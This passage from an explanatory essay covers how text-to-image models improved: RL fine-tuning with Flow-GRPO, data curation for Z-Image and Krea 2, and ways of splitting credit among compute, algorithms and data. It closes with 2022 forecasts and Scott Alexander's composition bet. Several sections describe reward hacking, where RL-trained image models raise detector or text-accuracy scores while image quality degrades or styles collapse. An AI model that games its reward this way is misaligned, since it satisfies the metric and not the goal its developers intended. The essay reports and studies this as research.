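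$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four pictures receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so $A$ is +1 for the successful pictures and −1 for the failures. Training then raises the probability of the steps that led to the successes and lowers the probability of those that led to the failures.

In flow matching, the starting noise normally determines the whole path to the picture, so the model has no steps to choose between. Liu and colleagues added fresh noise at each step and adjusted the formula so that the distribution of pictures stayed the same. They also cut the number of steps per picture during training from the usual 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast.

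One reward used an object detector to check images made from GenEval-style prompts. Another compared the lettering in a picture with the requested text and subtracted a fraction of a point for each wrong or missing letter, so "WELCOM" instead of "WELCOME" would score 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. To keep the model from changing too much, Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the original model. The table includes DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality. Higher is better in every column.

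| Reward | KL penalty | GenEval | Text accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | – | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | – | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | no | – | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | yes | – | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, the model got the requested objects or letters right but drew worse pictures. This is reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. When the reward was a model of human preferences, leaving out the penalty didn't lower image quality, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise produced almost the same image.

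Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.95 on GenEval, above GPT Image 1's 0.84, but its developers had trained it on the test's rules, so the higher score doesn't make it the better model. Some of the improvement was general, though. After training with two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly in 48% of attempts, up from 13%. On a separate benchmark, its score for placing objects rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for textures fell slightly.

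Combining rewards helps only partly. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO scores 56.6 on GenEval 2 when that test is the only reward, but 39.9 when the model also trains on three scores for prompt matching and human preference. *GARDO* (2025) finds that when Flow-GRPO is trained to write text correctly, it exploits that reward at the expense of image quality.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an autoregressive model, Janus-Pro, with several rewards. A reward for human preference led to garish colours, and one from an object detector led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward they tried also left faults such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. The team tested existing reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one visibly flawed. The human-preference reward scored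 the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, little better than guessing. ImageReward did so in 68%, and a new reward built from about 200 examples did so in 80%.

Even flawed rewards can be useful. On a separate benchmark, every reward that Hong and colleagues tested raised Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. Adding the new reward raised it to between 0.56 and 0.58.

### How Alibaba prepared Z-Image's data

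Recent developers combine all these methods. According to *Z-Image*, Alibaba's pipeline first estimated how heavily each picture was compressed, rated its sharpness and attractiveness, and discarded pictures with large blank areas. A classifier removed images made by AI because the team believed they would make the model's output less realistic. Another program grouped near-duplicates, taking about eight hours per billion pictures on eight H800 chips.

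The team then balanced the subjects in the training data. They built a map of concepts from Wikipedia, removed those that can't be drawn, and added popular ones from user prompts. During training, they sampled rare concepts more often than they would have appeared in a random sample. The team also used the model's failures to find gaps in the data. When asked for "squirrel fish", a Chinese dish, the model was likely to combine a squirrel with a fish, so the pipeline searched for more photographs of the dish.

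Each picture received five kinds of text, including long descriptions, tags and imitations of short, incomplete user prompts. The captioner copied out any lettering in its original language before describing the picture. In the team's experiments, explicitly recording the lettering was closely tied to how well the model wrote text.

After the main training, Alibaba fine-tuned several copies of the model on selected pictures, giving each copy a slightly different emphasis, and averaged their parameters. It then trained the model on preference pairs, starting with rendering text and counting objects. A vision-language model could label the images in these pairs as right or wrong, and people checked the labels. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded images for realism, attractiveness and how closely they followed the prompt, all at once.

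The company Krea chose its training data differently for its 2026 model, Krea 2. Lee (2026) argues in *Training Krea 2* that standard quality filters remove styles that artists want, such as the look of an old television screen. Krea also kept AI-made images out of its main training, because a model quickly picks up their recognisable look and is slow to lose it. The captioner kept failing to mention when a painting was hanging on a white wall, so a request for a painting could produce the wall as well. Krea ended up removing many such pictures.

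### Why data gains pass for algorithmic progress

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute two models needed to reach the same score. Any improvement that didn't come from compute then counts as algorithmic progress, even if it came from better data.

Photoroom's caption test shows how large the error can be. Both runs used the same network and training objective and practically the same compute, but changing the captions lowered the FID from 36.84 to 18.20. Under the scaling formula of Liang and colleagues, achieving that drop through compute alone would take about 20 times as much. An analyst who knew only the scores and the compute would therefore record a 20-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, when the gain came from the captions. The figure is rough because the formula uses a different version of FID, but the gain would be misattributed whatever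 its exact size.

Comparisons of real models also mix the effect of training data with that of other improvements. PixArt-α and MicroDiT needed little compute partly because PixArt-α trained on machine-written captions and MicroDiT trained on many pictures from other image generators.

Those totals usually also leave out the compute used to prepare the data. Suppose a captioner with 7 billion parameters processes 1,000 tokens for each picture. At two operations per parameter per token, captioning a billion pictures takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute used to train Stable Diffusion 1. Several later models can be trained on the same captions, which spreads that compute across projects.

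Improvements from data also spread more slowly than improvements from algorithms. Any developer can copy a training objective from a paper, but Meta's 1.1 billion pictures and Yandex's 110 billion pairs are private. Lee adds that a well-chosen collection stays valuable after training methods change.

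## Can the share of each cause be measured?

For image classification, the task of naming what a photograph shows, researchers estimate that about 45% of progress came from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data, though these figures are very uncertain. Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for image generators. By a rough calculation, cheaper chips account for 2% to 36% of one fall in training cost between 2022 and 2024. The result depends mainly on the assumed fall in chip prices, and also on whether the total includes a borrowed text encoder.

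### Effective compute

A method that needs half the compute for the same quality is worth as much as a doubled budget. Effective compute puts both on one scale:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{efficiency gain}$$

Efficiency gains are measured against an older method. Suppose a developer triples the training compute and adopts a method twice as efficient as the old one, so that effective compute rises sixfold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit using logarithms, which count a fourfold gain as twice a twofold gain. Here compute gets $\ln 3 / \ln 6$, or 61%, of the credit, and the method gets 39%.

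This simple version assumes that the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. Anson Ho, who explains the idea in a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, warns that it often doesn't.

### Shapley values

Logarithms also can't determine each cause's share when one cause changes the effect of another. Suppose a quality score rises by 2 points if a developer only adds compute, by 3 if the developer only improves the method, and by 10 with both. Compute then gets credit for 2 points if it is added first, but for 7 if it is added after the method improves.

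| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 2 | 8 |
| Method first | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. With three causes, each value is an average over six possible orders.

In this example, 5 of the 10 points appear only when both changes are present, and the average splits them equally. No experiment could show this rule for sharing credit to be right or wrong. When Ryan Murdock joined BigGAN to CLIP, neither model alone could generate an image from a sentence, so each would get half the credit for the new ability, however much work went into either.

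### The estimate for image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied Shapley values to more than a hundred networks that classify ImageNet's photographs. They took each network's accuracy, year, training compute and number of training pictures from the original papers, and fitted this model:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

$P$ is the accuracy, and $C$ and $D$ are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data. $\sigma$ turns each logarithm into a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies these two numbers, so a large amount of compute can't make up for a shortage of pictures. If the compute number is 0.9 and the data number is 0.8, the predicted accuracy is 72%.

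Effective compute depends on the year as well as on the actual compute:

$$C = \alpha_1 + 0.159 \times (\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \times \ln(\text{compute})$$

One year of better methods adds 0.159. To add as much with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or about 2.8. These values imply that better algorithms double effective compute every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the model to resampled versions of their data, the doubling time averaged about nine months, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. This interval corresponds to a yearly gain of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold.

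The shares also vary a great deal with the pair of networks. AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest in the table.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

Epoch AI's rounded overall figures of 45%, 45% and 10% do not show how the shares changed over time. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute and data mattered more in the later ones.

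The small dataset is the main weakness. Quite different parameter values fitted it almost equally well, and the effect of data was so hard to estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about which values were plausible. They also assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress, because they had too few networks to detect a change in the rate.

An older and simpler method is to pick one level of accuracy and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute after seven years, a halving every 16 months. The result depends heavily on the chosen level. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. An old method may need a vast amount of compute to reach a modern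 score, which makes any newer method look far more efficient.

### Why the result doesn't transfer to generators

This threshold problem is extreme for image generators. BigGAN could not draw a snow globe from a sentence with any amount of compute, so any text-to-image model would count as infinitely more efficient at that task.

Classification networks were also all scored on the same test with the same measure. Generators have had several tests and measures, and FID and preference ratings gave opposite rankings of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Only rough compute figures exist for BigGAN, at the start of the period, and none are available for the leading commercial products at its end.

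The fitted model would also attribute some gains to the wrong cause. It measures data by the number of pictures and leaves out their captions, so a gain from captions, such as Photoroom's halved FID, would be counted as an improvement in algorithms. It also has no term for a borrowed model like CLIP, or for the extra compute that guidance uses each time someone generates a picture.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collects work on such questions, but none of its ten latest items (to September 2026) is about image generators. The closest thing to a study of generators may be *Vision-centric generative AI models*, an August 2026 survey that compares model families by FID and size. It finds that GANs typically have 100 to 200 million parameters, diffusion models 400 to 700 million, and transformer models 1 to 4 billion for similar or slightly better scores. Parameter count is a poor guide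 to how long a network trained, so these figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

Researchers can still isolate one step by keeping compute nearly constant. Dhariwal and Nichol did this with horse and cat photographs, where their diffusion model used no classifier guidance.

| Photographs | Model | V100-days | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 |
| Horses | diffusion (ADM) | 116 | 2.57 |
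| Cats | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 |
| Cats | diffusion (ADM) | 92 | 5.57 |

The change of method lowered the FID by 33% and 23% with slightly less compute. But part of the gain on horses came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Without dropout, the FID was 2.95. StyleGAN2 also scored better on both collections under a variant of FID that is more sensitive to layout, so the share credited to even a single well-controlled step depends on the measure used.

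An analyst also cannot find the total gain by multiplying the gains from individual improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a series of improvements to small language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the model that combined the improvements saved only 7.9-fold.

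### Dividing one fall in cost

We can roughly answer a narrower question, which is how much of the fall in the cost of a given image quality comes from cheaper chips. Stable Diffusion 1 and MicroDiT are a suitable pair to compare because they are two years apart and have similar test scores.

The calculation assumes that the two models are equally good, that an hour on an H100 does the work of 2.5 hours on an A100, and that the price of the same amount of chip work fell by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.7. The second assumption makes MicroDiT's saving in chip time 118-fold. The low figure for the fall in price applies Epoch AI's growth rate of 6% a year before mid-2024 for two years. The high figure is the fall from $4 to $1.50 per A100-hour in the two projects' own cost estimates.

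With the low figure, the total saving is about 132-fold, and chip prices account for $\ln 1.12 / \ln 132$, or 2%, of it. With the high figure, the total saving is about 315-fold, and chip prices account for 17%. Everything else accounts for the remaining 83% to 98%.

If both totals include the training of a CLIP-like text encoder, the saving in compute falls to only about 6-fold. If that training cost the same per operation as the rest, the share due to chip prices becomes 6% to 36%.

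"Everything else" includes masking and a better network, but also faster software, a borrowed compressor and millions of training pictures made by other generators, so not all of it is algorithmic progress.

Other pairs are less suitable. Sehwag and colleagues compare MicroDiT's 2.6 days on one eight-chip machine with 37.6 days for PixArt-α, but they price both at the same rate, so the comparison can't show the effect of changes in chip prices. Hugging Face published an even cheaper run in 2026, but it has no comparable scores.

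The low share for chips is plausible because chips improve slowly. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which came out nine years earlier, in 2016. Such figures depend on what counts as an operation. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that "Huang's law", a popular claim about Nvidia's progress, compares 16-bit arithmetic on older chips with 4-bit arithmetic on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent progress.

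A similar estimate exists for a language model over a longer period. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and the nanochat project now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could combine 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better-optimised software and 8-fold better data. On a logarithmic scale, hardware would account for 28% of the fall and data for 33%. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, and the essay presents the other three as plausible guesses.

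### What language-model research has found wrong with such estimates

The best-known estimate for language models is as uncertain as the one for classifiers. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model fitted to 231 systems. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a total saving of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

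Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind that number. At small scale they could account for less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for changes they hadn't tested. They argue that some improvements save more as compute budgets grow. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold saving for an early form of the transformer. That saving and a better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at scale, together make up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct.

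If this is right, some of the apparent progress from new ideas came from applying one old idea with bigger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this can distort a growth rate. In their example, a series of ever larger transformers all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers.

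The experiments stopped at networks of 29 million parameters, though, and Ho notes that the conclusions extrapolate about five powers of ten beyond them. The two estimates also disagree about how much of the total gain came from the transformer. Ho's team put its share at about 20%, and Gundlach's put it at 72%.

Image models show only a hint of the same effect. In small experiments by Liang and colleagues, ten times the compute helped one transformer design more than another. No one has compared GANs with diffusion in this way, so a diffusion model's advantage over BigGAN could depend on the budget used for the comparison. Similarly, MicroDiT's 118-fold saving may not hold at Z-Image's budget.

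Another error is to credit algorithms with gains that came from better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that better data has mattered far more than most changes to networks and training. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for training a language model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The newest data gave the same benchmark results with 12 times less compute, and the newest recipe with 3.7 times less.

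Patel and Han warn that filtering may help small models most, because large ones can train on poor text without much harm. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. The two gains also overlap. Measured separately, they are 1.51-fold and 1.24-fold a year, which would multiply to 1.87-fold, but the joint gain was 1.57-fold.

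An image version of this experiment would be very useful. It would score the methods of several years with every combination of training sets and captions from those years. Degeorge and colleagues did a small part of this by training two networks on two sets of captions. Their results suggest that, on some measures, the effect of the captions depends strongly on the network. Full descriptions lowered COCO FID for the diffusion transformer but raised it slightly for TextRIN.

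Estimates can also confuse progress in matching existing models with progress in building better ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability in language models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. The older estimate is a factor of about 3 a year, but it covers an earlier period and leaves out later stages of training.

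Developers catching up with the leaders have an advantage because their models can learn from finished ones. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from, with 3% of that model's training compute. MicroDiT also learned partly from pictures made by other generators. Its low cost is therefore good evidence that matching older image quality quickly gets cheaper, but weak evidence of how fast the best images improve.

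Finally, it is easy to count one gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that someone could count the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also count the full growth in compute. By the definition of effective compute, only the growth in compute belongs in the total.

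Ho's own summary shows how uncertain these estimates are. The published estimates for language models range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Ho's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

### Hardware, diffusion or efficiency?

Without measured shares, writers have relied on judgement. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote in 2022 that the progress of deep learning in general was "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". "Making better use of hardware" can include latent diffusion, FlashAttention and the transformer, so it is hard to find an improvement that would count against the claim.

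The narrower claim that more compute with familiar methods was enough is easier to test, and the evidence is mixed. Parti became able to write the words on a kangaroo's sign just by being made larger. But changing only the captions halved Photoroom's FID, and pictures kept improving after 2022 although published compute figures did not keep rising. Gwern also conceded in the same essay that no one had expected diffusion models to take over.

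In October 2022 the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan credited diffusion, a new approach to the problem, and called classifier-free guidance the key piece that made that year's pictures possible. This fits the timing well. Guidance cut the FID by two-thirds in Ho and Salimans' test without a larger network, and all the leading systems of 2022 used some form of it. But diffusion and guidance can't explain the later improvements, because DALL-E 2 had both and still garbled letters and mixed up cubes.

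Alibaba presented Z-Image in 2025 as a challenge to the view that good image models must be very large. With 6 billion parameters, it competed with models several times its size, which is strong evidence against judging a model by its parameter count. It is weaker evidence against the importance of compute, because Z-Image took about nine times as many operations to train as Stable Diffusion 1, and the language model that encodes its prompts took about twice as many as Z-Image itself.

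These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different topics. Irpan's is about the jump in realism around 2022, Gwern's is about a decade of deep learning, and Alibaba's is about how to allocate a fixed budget.

### Two forecasts from 2022

An explanation should help to predict what happens next. In 2022 Gwern, in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, went through DALL-E 2's failures and argued that known techniques could fix all of them:

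- Anime and realistic faces were OpenAI's own restrictions, and other models already drew them.
- Garbled text came from the CLIP embedding, from training data with little lettering, or from a text encoder that receives words in chunks and so never gets their spelling. Developers could find or make pictures with more text, or enlarge the model.
- Confused scenes came from CLIP too. A text encoder taken from a real language model would help a great deal.

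The prediction came true, and some of the reasons given for it were right. Imagen's large language encoder improved positions and lettering, and captions that carefully recorded lettering helped DALL-E 3 and Z-Image. In a 2026 update, Gwern writes that people have largely forgotten the problem of text in images.

This is less useful as evidence about causes, because Gwern's list of remedies included more compute, better data and a better encoder, and success by any of these routes would have confirmed the list. But this does count against the idea that readable text needed some unknown breakthrough.

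Irpan also correctly expected at least two more years of obvious next improvements, but was not yet convinced that models could learn from machine-made data without copying its faults. A year later, OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on captions that were 95% machine-written. Still, the worry had some basis, since Alibaba and Krea both kept AI-made pictures out of their main training data.

### The bet on composition

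Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a more precise forecast. In June 2022 he bet a reader $100 that image models would handle complicated scenes within three years. His post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* lists the five prompts used to judge the bet. One asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Another asked for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures.

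Three months later, Alexander claimed victory. Google's Imagen had succeeded on the prompts for a cat in a top hat, the llama, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Imagen did not generate images of people, so the prompts used robots instead.

Many readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly on the best llama, whose "bell" looked like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer or stood in a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Alexander agreed to wait.

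Forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would satisfy Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023, but none did. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results.

| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
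| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 of 5 |

Different judges could score the same model differently. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Imagen 3 four out of five. GPT-4o's result was harder to dispute because it got every prompt right on the first try. Gwern, the referee both sides had named, agreed that Alexander had won.

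The psychologist Gary Marcus accepts that result but not the conclusion that image models have mastered composition. He objects in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander also found a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong.

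Marcus is right that five known prompts are a poor test of a general ability, but there is other evidence of improvement. On GenEval's prompts about position, the pass rate rose from 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 75% for GPT Image 1. Because GenEval's prompts are also public and describe much simpler scenes than Marcus's, this is evidence of a large improvement but not of mastery.

Imagen's early success in the bet most likely came from its text encoder. Imagen did better than DALL-E 2, although Epoch AI estimates that DALL-E 2 used about seven times as much training compute, even when Imagen's total includes its encoder. This matches Alexander's guess, from before the bet, that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems. He later took Imagen's success as a sign that "simple scaling and normal progress" might be enough, but the compute estimates count against that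 explanation. GPT-4o's success is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the design, the data and the amount of compute at once and published too little to separate their effects.
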